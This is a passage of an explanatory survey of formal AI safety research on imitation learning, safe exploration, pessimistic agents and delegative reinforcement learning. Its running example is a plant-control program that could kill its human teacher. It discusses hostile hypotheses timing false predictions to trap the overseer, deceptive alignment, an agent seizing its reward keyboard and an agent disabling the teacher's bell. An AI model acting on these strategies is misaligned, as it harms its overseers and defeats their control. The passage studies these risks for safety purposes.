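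Christiano argued that such routes exist, because a subroutine can be longer than the program that generates it. For example, a short program can compute the first million digits of π and add them up, but writing out those digits would take more than three million bits. In the same way, the shortest model of a person might be a program that generates the honest model and then runs it, with the honest model being longer than that entire program.

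In the π example, we can easily fix the problem by keeping the short procedure that generates the digits and leaving out the adding. Cohen's argument needs the same to be possible for a hostile planner. An honest hypothesis should be able to use whatever reasoning the planner uses to compress the technician's behaviour, without adopting its hostile goal. Christiano thought this step was the real difficulty. He added that if it always worked, nobody would need the imitator, because the simplest hypothesis would already be safe. Cohen replied that this was his main view, and that he worked on inner alignment in case it was wrong.

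Demski thinks nobody knows how to prove a lower limit on the length of a hostile hypothesis relative to an honest one. Any model that predicts people has to represent goals and planning, so a hostile hypothesis may need little extra code to do its own planning. He also suspects that a short piece of injected code could turn any hypothesis into a treacherous one. If so, the true hypothesis couldn't be much shorter than the shortest treacherous one, but by the calculation with patches, the agent still wouldn't need many queries. It would need many in Christiano's case, where the hostile hypothesis has a shortcut that the honest one lacks.

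A prior could also penalise slow programs, in the hope that scheming takes time. Demski doubts that this helps. A person uses about the same amount of brain activity for each new response, so a time limit long enough to allow a model of the technician also allows a program as clever as she is. And if a treacherous move requires one long calculation, a program that has to run for years anyway can spread the calculation over those years.

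### Spreading out or striking together

Suppose there are 1,024 hostile hypotheses with equal weight. If they all make their false prediction on the same night, one answer eliminates them. If half of the remaining hypotheses make theirs each time, eliminating them all takes ten or eleven answers. If each makes its false prediction on a different night, it takes 1,024. Cohen and Christiano disagreed about which pattern to expect from hypotheses that contain competent planners.

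Cohen expected the planners' attempts to cluster in time, because some moments are better than others for changing the world and planners with different goals will often choose the same ones. Spreading the attempts out would wear down the teacher, but only planners that had not yet acted would benefit. A planner that acts early and triggers a query loses its weight, so it gains nothing from her exhaustion. He compared wearing her down to a public good, which everyone would like to have but nobody has a reason to provide.

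Christiano replied that a moment when many hostile planners would attack is a bad time to attack. If an attempt then has a 99.99% chance of triggering a query, a competent planner will wait for a time when a query is less likely. In his example, the operators have a budget of a billion queries and face two billion competent hostile planners. At some of the two billion best opportunities, the learner must query with a probability of at most one half. The planners can therefore do at least half as much harm as the two-billionth-best opportunity allows.

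In Cohen's design, however, a false prediction can trigger a query on any night while the truth is in the top set, not just on nights the operators chose in advance to guard. A planner that understood this would see that α was low enough to defeat it, and its only chance would be that the operators got tired of answering and raised α. Cohen doubted that any planner would accept being refuted so that the others could benefit later. He also cared about the long-run share of steps at which the program asks, rather than the total number of queries, so for him a delayed attempt could count as a success.

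Both arguments seem correct under their own assumptions. Cohen's rule has no budget, unlike Christiano's operators. A real technician has one too, since she sleeps and eventually retires. The two-billionth-best opportunity to kill her may also be almost as good as the best. A plan to take over a country might depend on a rare crisis, but the relief valve can kill her on any night she is in the control room. If the plant's owner decides after 1,000 calls that the bell is a nuisance and raises α, the planners that waited have lost very little.

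The owner also can't tell from the number of queries when the last one will come. Demski points out that for a set of programs up to a given length, the best general limit on the time until they agree is a busy beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. One hypothesis might first disagree after thirty years, so the owner can't plan to send the technician home once the program has finished learning.

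Queries can also do harm. A hostile hypothesis can choose when the learner asks for help by disagreeing with the others, and Demski regards this as the most serious objection to the whole approach. A self-driving car, for example, might ask for help in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre. Cohen answered that each hostile hypothesis gets only one such moment before it loses its weight. He added that the program could alert the human a few steps ahead whenever a query became likely, and could ask at random one time in a million to obscure any message that the timing might carry. He doubted that even a billion well-timed requests for help could cause human extinction.

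A single hostile hypothesis could still kill the technician. Suppose a pipe is leaking gas in the corridor between her office and the panel. The hypothesis only has to make a false prediction at that moment to trigger the bell, and she will walk through the gas to answer it. The program never opens the valve. The hypothesis loses all its weight as soon as she answers, but she may die before she reaches the panel. This would violate Kosoy's last assumption, and a smaller α makes it more likely because more hypotheses can then trigger the bell.

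### What no human has done

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that we should be very surprised if hostile hypotheses mattered at all. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A program that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and training pushes an advanced imitator towards being a good one. Anyone who claims otherwise should have to justify every step carefully.

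They then answer six opposing arguments, two of which are relevant to the hostile hypotheses. The Cartesian demon argument, as they call it, comes from a 2016 essay by Christiano, who considers it only possibly correct. A predictor of a complicated world has to consider complicated models. In some of these, intelligent beings evolve inside a simulated universe, guess that somebody may be using their universe to make predictions, and start broadcasting records that match important places in other worlds. If the broadcast matches the technician's log, that universe gains weight as a hypothesis about her, and its inhabitants can then broadcast a well-timed false entry.

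Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings' luck adds to the description length of the hypothesis. Out of all the records they could broadcast, the beings have to hit on this plant and this technician. If they improve their odds by choosing only from worlds that are important and easy to exploit, the predictor could draw from the same list directly and leave out the beings, giving a simpler hypothesis.

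This repeats the earlier dispute about subroutines. The beings can work out which worlds are worth exploiting, whereas a direct hypothesis has to specify them. Cohen and Hutter are right if "important and exploitable" has a short definition, and Christiano is right if the shortest way to specify it is to simulate beings who care about it. In the 2021 discussion, Kosoy conceded to Christiano that a hostile simulation could greatly shorten the part of a hypothesis that locates the data within its universe. She proposed a different prior that would allow every hypothesis plenty of room for this part, so that shortening it would bring no advantage. Christiano feared that any prior people wrote down would leave some other gap to exploit.

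In the deceptive alignment argument, a planner inside a neural network imitates humans during training so that training won't change its goal, then acts on that goal once people start to use the network. Cohen and Hutter note that Hubinger and colleagues made this argument in 2019 about agents that seek reward, and give two reasons why it fails for imitators. First, such a planner has never observed any effect of its choices beyond the current computation, so it has no need to believe that it lives on Earth or that its world will continue after the next update. Second, during training the planner only approves the output of the part that does the imitating. A part that approves every output could do the same job, so training should gradually remove the planner. They concede that this second reason is not conclusive and depends on how the network is built.

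Only the first reason applies to an ideal Bayesian learner. If a planner needs extra beliefs about where it is and what its predictions will cause, these add to its length and lower its prior weight. But Bayes' rule never edits a hypothesis, so it can't remove the planner through gradual changes.

The replies to the simple argument came from a forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's 2024 preprint. Matthew Barnett agreed with the conclusion but objected that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so history can't show what people would do if they could. He thought imitators were probably safe because they wouldn't become powerful enough to take control. Vasco Grilo, who had posted the preprint, replied that most people lose interest in more power once they are comfortable, and that a good imitator would do the same. Barnett would have been surprised if fewer than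 one person in ten wanted ten trillion dollars without broad consent, given the chance. Geoffrey Miller pointed out that some people do want mass death, so the outcome depends heavily on whom the program imitates. Grilo expected that such people would never train the most powerful models.

### One teacher

Cohen and Hutter's argument concerns extinction and doesn't cover the death of one teacher. People have killed their supervisors, colleagues and teachers. Far more often, they have removed them in milder ways, by locking them out of an account, ignoring their calls or having them dismissed. A perfect imitator of people in general would do all of these things about as often as people do.

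Barnett's objection is weaker here, however. Nobody has ever been in a position to control humanity, but many workers have had the means to kill a colleague on any ordinary shift, and almost none have. So there is evidence about what people do when they are able to kill someone. It shows that they rarely do it, whereas Cohen and Hutter could say "never" about taking control of humanity. An imitator that matched people in this respect would be about as dangerous as a human colleague, a risk most workplaces accept.

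A single killing is also much harder than a world takeover to tell apart from normal behaviour. Cohen and Hutter rely on a program that took over the world being easy to distinguish from any human. A program that matches the technician on 9,999 nights out of 10,000 and opens the valve on the other night has an error rate of 0.01%. Demski notes that even if errors are guaranteed to be very rare, one can still happen at the worst possible time.

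Her own log is not enough to answer the question either. It contains no night on which she gassed herself, because she is alive. If the risk were the same every night, 10,000 nights without a gassing would show, with 95% confidence, that the probability is below about 3 in 10,000 per night. That still allows about one death every nine years. The program would need about three billion nights to lower the limit to one in a billion from the log alone. A tighter limit than the log supports has to come from the prior, through hypotheses that already reflect how rarely people open a valve like this one.

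## Can a learner surpass its teacher without trying fatal actions?

At best, an imitator runs the plant as well as the technician does. If she wastes a tenth of the electricity, a perfect imitator will too. To do better, the program needs a measure of success other than how closely it matches her. In reinforcement learning, this measure is the reward, a number the program receives after each action. The program looks for the policy that brings the most reward over time. But it has to find out which actions bring reward, and some actions may kill her.

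### What a guarantee of optimality demands

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies asymptotic optimality, a guarantee that Lattimore and Hutter defined in 2011. An agent's value is its expected discounted reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between the best achievable value and its own goes to zero with probability one. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over all steps so far goes to zero. With two slot machines, a strongly optimal agent's probability of pulling the worse one must go to zero, while a weakly optimal agent may keep returning to it as long as those pulls become a negligible share of the total.

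Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that this standard is ruinous, even though it ignores past mistakes and counts only what the agent can still achieve from the present history.

The proof compares two worlds that differ only in what happens after one untried action. Suppose that action is opening the relief valve while the technician is in the control room, and that the program currently earns 0.7 per step. In the true world, opening the valve kills her. In the second world, it brings the maximum reward of 1 per step forever. Until the valve opens, both worlds produce the same observations and rewards, so a program that never opens it behaves the same way in both. In the second world, that program could raise its value from 0.7 to 1 at any time by opening the valve. Because it never does, the gap of 0.3 never closes, and the program is not asymptotically optimal there. A program guaranteed to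 be asymptotically optimal must therefore open the valve in the second world, and since it can't tell the worlds apart beforehand, it must open it in the true world too.

The second world can be as improbable as we like, because the guarantee has to hold in every computable environment. The technician can't dissuade the program by warning it that the valve would kill her, because she gives the same warning in the second world.

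One test isn't enough, because in some possible worlds the reward arrives only after the second opening, or only after the hundredth, so the agent has to keep opening the valve. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call the general result the Try Everything Lemma. From any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, a strongly optimal agent carries out every computable plan, for any number of steps in a row, infinitely often. If each opening has at least a 1% chance of killing the technician, her chance of surviving 500 openings is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

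The proof needs one assumption about the true environment, which Cohen, Catt and Hutter call No Heaven: no course of action there has a value approaching 1. If the program already earned nearly the maximum, the second world would offer nothing better. With this assumption, the theorem reads:

*For any event, with probability one, either the event happens or it becomes inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent.*

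An event is inaccessible once the agent no longer has recurring, recognisable opportunities to cause it with some fixed probability above zero. For weakly optimal agents, the theorem covers only events whose opportunities make up a lasting share of all steps.

Thompson sampling has the weak guarantee if the truth is among its hypotheses. In the plant, the data never count against the second world while the valve stays shut, so a program using Thompson sampling will eventually draw that world at random and open the valve. A Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward may stop exploring, with the lasting errors described earlier, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider that reasonable given their theorem. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and was bothered that he could never find out.

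The paper's title refers to the agent's own destruction. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call an agent incapacitated if that event becomes inaccessible, since a capable agent in the real world can normally destroy itself. It would be good, however, for the technician's death to become inaccessible. An engineer could weld the relief valve shut, but a program that controls a building full of ammonia has many other ways to kill her, and removing all of them could leave it with little to control.

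### Exploring only where there is a way back

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming ergodicity, which means that every state is reachable from every other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that most physical systems would break before the agent had explored much. They proposed letting the agent explore only under δ-safe policies. A policy is δ-safe if an agent recalled at a random moment can return to its home state with probability at least δ. For example, a helicopter learning to fly should be able to land whenever its fuel runs low.

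Moldovan and Abbeel show that a list of forbidden actions can't replace this definition. In one of their examples, a safe policy and a fatal one take the same action from the same starting state and diverge only later. In another, the agent knows that one of two routes leads back but not which one, so setting out is still unsafe. Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every such problem quickly. They therefore impose a stricter condition that a computer can check, and their experiments include exploring Martian terrain. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offers similar guarantees with less computation, for a rover that starts from places known to be safe.

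Whether this protects the technician depends on how the engineer defines the home state. If the definition lists only temperatures and pressures, the program can gas her and then restore them all. If it also requires her to be alive, her safety still depends on the program's estimate of what the valve does, which it uses to calculate the chance of returning home. If the program assigns a 90% probability to the vent being harmless, opening the valve could pass the test at δ = 0.9.

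### Letting the teacher explore

Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose a different remedy, an agent called Mentee that never explores by itself. It either takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs or hands control to a mentor, their term for the teacher. The more it expects to learn from watching her, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the limit, it earns at least as much reward as she would, and its probability of deferring to her goes to zero.

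In one experiment, Mentee moved around a ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps that gave a reward of −30 for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor at about 7% of steps. So a learner can surpass its teacher without trying fatal actions, although a teacher who wanders at random is easy to beat. Mentee also has no general guarantee of safety, because when it acts alone it acts on its best guess, which can be fatal if it has generalised badly.

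### The pessimistic agent

The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* replaces the best guess with a worst case. At each time step it does the following:

1. It updates the weights of its world models, which predict observations and rewards, on everything it has observed. It also updates a separate set of mentor models, but only on the actions the mentor chose.
2. It ranks the world models by weight and adds them to a set, heaviest first, until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1.
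3. It finds the pessimistic value of each policy, which is the lowest value the policy has under any model in the set. It selects the policy with the highest pessimistic value, Y.
4. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random, according to their weights, and calculates X, the value of following that mentor in that world. It also draws a positive random number Z, for example between 0 and 2. If X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent takes the action its own policy prescribes.

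A larger β lets in more models and makes the agent more cautious, as a smaller α did for the imitator.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the true mentor are among the agent's models, and that the actual reward never falls below some small positive number. Under these assumptions, they prove that the agent's policy has at least as much value as the mentor's in the limit, and that the probability of the agent querying the mentor goes to zero.

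Their other result concerns unprecedented events. An event E is a set of histories that each end in an action, so E happens at the moment of the action. Take a copy of the true world model and change one thing: once E has happened, the reward is 0 for ever. Call this copy the ruin model for E. The theorem can then be written as:

*The probability that the agent itself ever makes E happen for the first time is at most (1 − β) / (prior weight of the ruin model for E).*

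The mentor may still cause E, either by herself or when the agent defers to her. The ruin model must also be among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world model that a computer can run within certain limits of time and memory, and by covering only events that a computer can check within related limits.

Until E happens, the ruin model and the true model make identical predictions, so no data can distinguish them. As long as the ruin model is in the set, any policy that would cause E at the next step has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent prefers any policy with a positive pessimistic value, and if there is none, it defers. The remaining risk is that an unlucky run of observations lowers the weight of both models until the ruin model drops out of the set. The bound limits this risk using the same argument, about a gambler in a fair game, that kept the truth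 in the imitator's top set.

Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior relied on the same kind of model, which could stop the program from ever ringing the bell. Here, such a model can stop the program from killing the person who answers the bell.

### A purge that may kill the technician

Suppose nobody has ever purged air from the plant's pipes through the relief line. A purge would make the compressors more efficient, but it would also fill the control room with ammonia and kill the technician. The compressors would keep running, and the program would keep receiving reward. The program has three world models and can choose only between the usual settings and the purge.

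| World model | Weight | Value of usual settings | Value of purge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The purge is harmless | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| The purge kills her, and the reward continues (true) | 0.08 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| The purge kills her, and the reward is 0 afterwards | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0 |

With β = 0.95, the set contains the first two models, whose combined weight is 0.98. The purge has a pessimistic value of 0.9, so the program carries it out and kills her. One of the models in the set predicted her death, but the program is pessimistic only about reward, and under that model her death does not reduce its reward.

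With β = 0.99, the set also includes the third model, which is the ruin model for this event. The pessimistic value of the purge falls to 0, so the program keeps the usual settings. She survives because the set includes this model, even though the model is false.

The theorem limits the risk to 0.01/0.02, or 50%, for β = 0.99 and to 5% for β = 0.999. In this example, the actual risk is zero in both cases. The three models agree about everything that happens before a purge, so their weights never change.

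The program may still ring the bell. Suppose β is 0.99 and the program assigns a 30% probability to the technician purging the pipes tonight. With probability 0.3 × 0.98, it draws the mentor model in which she does so, together with one of the first two world models. X is then 0.9, which exceeds Y by 0.2, and Z is below 0.2 one time in ten. So the program defers to her with a probability of about 3%. If she knows where the relief line leads, she keeps the usual settings, and the program becomes less likely to ask. If she doesn't know, she may purge the pipes herself and die, which the theorem permits because she chose the action.

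A reward that depends on the teacher could make lower values of β sufficient. In the forum post that presents the pessimistic agent, Cohen compares two hypotheses that an advanced agent might form about its reward. The first is that the reward depends on how satisfied the human operators are, and the second is that it depends on which keys someone presses on a particular keyboard. An agent that believed only the second would gain by seizing the keyboard. If its set of hypotheses also includes the first, seizing the keyboard has a low pessimistic value, because the operators would be unhappy about it. Cohen's intuition is that including the first hypothesis requires much less pessimism than a strong guarantee from the theorem would, though the paper doesn't claim to have settled the matter.

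### Is the loss of the teacher an unprecedented event?

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* assumes that the agent can defer at any time step and that the mentor will then choose an action. The model has no state where the mentor is absent. As with the imitator, an engineer has to decide separately what a query returns after the mentor dies.

Her death is also not an event in the paper's strict sense, because it comes after the action that causes it. But "the program takes an action that will probably kill the technician" is an event, since it happens when the program acts. Cohen makes this point about delayed consequences in general, but warns that such an event may be too complex for the agent's models to cover. He adds that more complex events require a higher β.

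The requirement can be severe. Suppose the prior halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its description, and adding this event to the true world model takes 100 bits. The ruin model then has 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the true model's weight. Even if the true model has half of all the weight, limiting the risk to 1% requires 1 − β to be about 4 × 10⁻³³. Letting the mentor act first, as with the imitator, can't change the ratio of the two models' weights, because both models predict those steps equally well. In this example, it could at most double the ruin model's weight.

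The theorem also protects against an event only until it first happens. Suppose the log records that a technician chose a wrong valve setting three years ago and died. Under the ruin model for "an action that will probably kill the technician on duty", the reward would have been 0 ever since. The program has kept receiving nonzero reward, so that model now has a weight of exactly zero, and the theorem offers no protection against a second such death.

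The present technician may still be protected, because "an action that will probably kill a second technician" is still unprecedented, and the first death didn't rule out the ruin model for that event. But the event takes more bits to describe, so the same bound requires a β even closer to 1. An owner who chose β with the first death in mind can't assume that this β also covers the second. By the paper's definition, only events in the agent's own history count, so a death from before the log began would not set a precedent.

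Protection against milder forms of removal is easier to lose. If a storm cuts the cable to the bell and the plant runs well for a week, the program has evidence that it can act while the bell is disconnected and still earn its reward. It would still be unprecedented for the program to cut the cable itself, since the storm made the earlier cut.

Once the technician is gone for any reason, the agent also loses its fallback, which is to defer to her when Y = 0, meaning it has found a plausible disaster behind every option. If her query channel then returns the null action and doing nothing bursts a pipe, the theorem still holds, because every action at a query step counts as the mentor's. The performance result doesn't rule this out either. It compares the agent with the mentor's policy from the present history onwards, so after her death the benchmark is whatever policy the engineer has assigned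 to a dead mentor.

### The price of caution

Cohen and Hutter's proof that the pessimistic agent surpasses its mentor covers only a toy case. The mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of ½, so her average reward is 0.75. In the long run, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time for any value of β, so it surpasses her using only actions she already takes.

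This example also shows a weakness in the guarantee. An outside observer who suspects a biased coin will eventually become 99% certain of it, which would rarely happen if the mentor made every choice. If β is high enough, the agent probably won't make the choice that takes the observer past 99%, so the mentor makes it. Similarly, if the technician raises or lowers the pressure setting at random each night, the program could bring the pressure to one step below bursting and leave the last increase to her. To prevent this, β must be high enough to cover the event "an action that makes a burst likely", as well as the burst itself.

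To go beyond what the technician already does, the program has to do something unprecedented, and the theorem applies to good and bad events alike. If the harmless model of the purge had been true, the program with β = 0.99 would still have stayed at 0.7 when it could have had 0.9, and it would have discovered the loss only if she tried the purge herself. With the less cautious β = 0.95, it would have collected the extra 0.2, but it would also have killed her if the purge had been deadly.

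Nobody has a general estimate of how much this reduces reward. As an informal guide, Cohen and Hutter say that a 99% pessimistic agent should act on patterns that its observations make at least 99% likely to be real. They hesitantly suggest that people overlook such patterns very often, which would leave room for modest gains over a human mentor. Cohen is less sure in the forum post, where he expects a more pessimistic agent to need more observations before it acts and to be less likely to exceed human performance. He does not know how useful an agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for us to trust.

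In a later post, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen notes that the agent can't act at all if every action could plausibly end badly. Demonstrations help because they soon disprove models that predict ruin from ordinary actions. He also proposes making an agent pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether it is telling a lie, and risk-neutral about everything else. In the plant, the question could be whether the technician can still give true answers. The program could then try the purge if the only doubt was about the electricity bill. The original theorem was attractive because nobody had to define the bad event, but with this proposal somebody would have to define the question and supply examples of both answers.

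Some evidence suggests that caution need not reduce performance much. A team at AI Safety Camp, mentored by Cohen, trained a pessimistic agent with a safe mentor. According to *how teams went about their research at ai safety camp*, the agent came to exceed the mentor's ability, avoided unsafe outcomes with high probability and eventually stopped asking for help. The team built its own version because the original agent needs too much computation in all but very simple environments. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) use safety critics, which are trained to estimate how dangerous an action is. Adjusting the critic's caution to its uncertainty reduced safety violations by about 40% while keeping rewards competitive or better. Trained systems may therefore lose some performance because they apply caution in the wrong places. But a 40% reduction still leaves most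 of the violations, and a single violation would be enough to kill the technician.

The performance guarantee also holds only in the limit, so it doesn't limit how much reward the agent loses along the way. Cohen and Hutter note that traps make it impossible to bound this total loss, called regret, in general environments. Plaut and colleagues instead look for such bounds under narrower assumptions about the world and the help available.

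## How much help does a learner need when some mistakes cannot be undone?

Regret is the total reward a benchmark policy would be expected to earn from the start, minus the total the learner earns. It includes everything the learner loses while learning. The benchmark can be the best possible policy or the teacher's own. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, the average loss per step falls to zero. For example, a learner with a regret of √T loses 1% of the maximum reward over 10,000 steps and 0.1% over a million.

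Without help, no learner can guarantee this in a world with traps like "Heaven or Hell". *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) pairs that world with a second one in which the effects of the two actions are swapped. Suppose the good action earns 1 at every step, the bad one ends all reward forever, and the program starts with action A with probability p. Its expected loss over T steps is then about (1 − p)T in the world where A is good and pT in the world where A is bad. These add up to T, so whatever p is, the loss is at least T/2 in one of the worlds.

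A technician who knew which action was good could prevent this by answering a single question. In larger worlds, the number of questions the learner must ask depends on what it can assume about her.

### Doing only what the teacher might do

Kosoy's world has a finite number of states and actions. The current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, and the reward depends on the state. The program starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each describing both the plant and the technician. At every step, the program either acts or delegates to the technician. If it delegates, her action has the same effect as if the program had taken it, and the program sees which action she took.

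Kosoy calls the teacher ε-sane if two things are true in every state:

1. She never takes an action that reduces the reward still obtainable in the long run.
2. She takes some optimal action with a probability above ε.

The second condition is easy for her to meet. A technician who finds the best compressor speed one night in forty and wastes electricity on the others meets it with ε = 0.02.

The program then works as follows:

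1. At the start of each interval of fixed length, it draws a hypothesis at random, according to the weights, and adopts a policy that is optimal if that hypothesis is true.
2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses that remain. If any of them gives the technician a probability of zero of taking that action in this state, the program delegates.
3. After each step, it updates the weights on everything it observed and discards any hypothesis whose weight is below a threshold η.

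Cohen and colleagues' imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses assigns to it. Kosoy's learner only checks whether that probability is above zero. Suppose the remaining hypotheses assign a probability of 0.025 or 0.05 to the technician picking the best compressor speed. The imitator would pick it by itself one night in forty, but Kosoy's learner can pick it every night. Kosoy's learner can therefore surpass the technician using only actions that she sometimes takes. It also never opens the relief valve by itself if she never would, as long as it hasn't discarded the true hypothesis.

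The proof limits the number of delegations by counting information. With N equally likely hypotheses, the program's initial uncertainty, measured as entropy, is ln N, and it can't fall below zero. The program typically delegates because the hypothesis it has drawn says that the technician takes the action with a probability above ε, while another says that she never does. Each has a weight of at least η, so her answer provides, on average, an amount of information of at least the order of ηε. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most of the order of

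ln N / (ηε)

With N = 10, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, this is about 11,500. The agent also learns from rewards. If the adopted policy earns less than the best one would, the shortfall is evidence against the hypothesis behind that policy, so such intervals can't continue indefinitely.

The remaining danger is that the program discards the true hypothesis. Kosoy shows that the probability of this is at most η(N − 1), which is 9% here. Lowering this bound to 1% requires reducing η to about 0.0011, which raises the limit on delegations to about 104,000.

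The final theorem uses discounted rewards. Let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective number of steps, where γ is the discount factor. If η shrinks in proportion to H^(−1/4), the average loss per step shrinks at the same rate, while the number of delegations grows like H^(1/4). But the constants are large. With ten hypotheses, ten actions and ε = 0.02, the bound on the average loss is below 1, the maximum possible loss, only if H is above about 138 million, which is 263 years at one step per minute. This calculation sets an unspecified constant in the theorem to 1 and assumes that non-fatal mistakes do no lasting harm, so it is probably optimistic.

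A commenter asked Kosoy whether her approach is safer than having a human review everything the program does. She answered that the current version is more or less a way to need fewer reviews. The commenter also worried that the program might build a dangerous gadget without the teacher recognising the danger. Kosoy expects that a careful teacher wouldn't carry out complicated plans without understanding them, in which case the program couldn't carry them out either.

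### Teachers who make mistakes

In the 2021 discussion of his imitator, Cohen asked Kosoy whether there is any limit on how likely her learner is to fall into a trap that the teacher falls into with a probability of one in a billion. Kosoy confirmed that there isn't. Because one in a billion is more than zero, the action passes the learner's check, and the learner could take it every night. Cohen's imitator would be at most twice as likely as the teacher to take it at any one step, provided the truth is in its top set.

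Kosoy's proof requires the teacher's probability of an unsafe action to be exactly zero. She said it would be straightforward to allow a small probability δ, far below ε, but the learner would need to know δ and ε to achieve the best regret bound. Cohen wanted to limit the ratio between the learner's risk and the teacher's without anyone having to guess how often the teacher falls into each of countless possible traps. An engineer using his imitator only has to guess the prior weight of the truth. Kosoy attributed the difference to their aims, since his learner only has to copy the teacher and hers has to come close to the best possible performance. A learner that makes a habit of actions the teacher rarely takes needs some way to tell which of them are good and which are fatal.

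Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes a less strict assumption. Only the teacher knows the reward, and the program has to infer it from her choices. She may take any action, but large mistakes are much rarer than small ones. If an action loses a share L of the total long-run value, its probability is e^(−βL) times that of her most likely action, where β measures how rational she is.

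Kosoy illustrates this with three actions, which in the plant could be running the compressors (reward 1), idling for one step (reward 0) and opening the relief valve (reward 0 forever). To put numbers on her example, suppose the number of steps that count, t, is one million and β is 100,000. Idling once loses a millionth of the total, so the technician idles e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905 times as often as she runs the compressors. She runs them 52.5% of the time and, left to herself, earns little more than half the possible reward. The program delegates to her for roughly the first t^(2/3) = 10,000 steps and counts her choices. She should run the compressors about 5,250 times, five standard deviations above an even split. From then on, the program runs them at every step. It loses about 0.5% of the total reward during the delegated steps.

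In general, this learner acts alone only if some action has an expected loss below β⁻¹t^(−1/3), which is one ten-millionth here. Over a million steps, losses of that size can add up to 0.1. So the guarantee allows roughly a 10% chance that the program falls into a trap, even though the technician's own chance at each step is about e^(−100,000), which has more than 43,000 zeros after the decimal point. The theorem also requires β to grow faster than t^(2/3), so the teacher must be more careful the longer the program runs.

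Kosoy also considers a teacher who has beliefs about how the world works but doesn't know whether they are true. The learner then comes to do as well as possible according to those beliefs. If the technician wrongly thinks the relief valve vents through the roof, the program will act on the same mistake.

### The chance of surviving every night

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Plaut, Zhu and Russell, does not use a Bayesian posterior and measures success differently. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of these payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Regret is the teacher's probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether minus the learner's.

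Suppose the technician's payoff is 0.9999 on each of 1,000 nights. Her product is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905. The program matches her on 990 nights, but on the other ten its payoff is 0.95. Its product is

0.9999⁹⁹⁰ × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.906 × 0.599 ≈ 0.542

The regret is therefore 0.36. Most of this would not show in an ordinary average, because the program's average payoff is only 0.0005 below hers. For the same reason, sublinear regret is not enough here. Plaut, Zhu and Russell require the total regret to go to zero as T grows. This is possible because the learner knows T in advance and can be more careful when T is larger.

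The learner never sees a payoff. It would know whether an explosion happened, but not how likely it was, so it learns only from the teacher's answers. An assumption called local generalization lets it apply an answer to similar situations. For any two situations x and x′, using in x the action that the teacher would choose in x′ changes the payoff by at most L times the distance between x and x′. With L = 0.02 per bar, for instance, reusing an answer the teacher gave at a pressure 0.1 bar away lowers the payoff by at most 0.002.

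This alone doesn't make the problem solvable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the number of queries is sublinear, the worst-case regret goes to 1. This means that in some worlds the teacher is perfectly safe but the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe. The result holds even if the learner knows L and every future situation in advance.

The proof represents each situation as a number between 0 and 1 and divides that range into f equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and an answer in one section gives no information about the others. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and worst in the middle, where it carries a risk of L/(2f). With a million steps, 1,000 queries, 30,000 sections and L = 1, the learner never asks for help in at least 29 out of 30 sections. It has to guess there and is wrong about half the time, so it makes about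 483,000 wrong guesses with an average risk of 1 in 120,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−4), or 2%, compared with 100% for the teacher.

The number of sections must be between the number of queries and the number of steps. With fewer sections than queries, the learner could ask about each one. With a million sections, each mistake would carry so little risk that even a learner that was wrong every time would have at least a 61% chance of surviving. The theorem doesn't rule out a learner that asks at a fixed rate, such as one step in a hundred, but that learner would never become independent.

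### Asking about unfamiliar situations

The teacher in this proof follows no pattern that anyone could learn. The VC dimension of a class of policies is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. In the construction above, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit. By contrast, the policies that shut down the compressor whenever the pressure exceeds some fixed value form a class with a VC dimension of 1, because none of them shuts it down at 10 bar but leaves it running at 11.

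Plaut, Zhu and Russell's positive result requires the teacher's policy to belong to a known class with a finite VC dimension, and no narrow range of situations to be too likely. An adversary may choose the situations freely if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that limits how many mistakes the adversary can force. These are the usual conditions for learning without catastrophes. For two possible actions, the algorithm is:

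1. With some probability p, ask the teacher regardless of the situation, and reduce the weight of every policy that predicted her answer wrongly.
2. Otherwise, draw a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it recommends.
3. Find the most similar past situation in which the algorithm asked because the situation was unfamiliar and she chose that action. If it is farther away than a distance r, ask her. If not, take the action.

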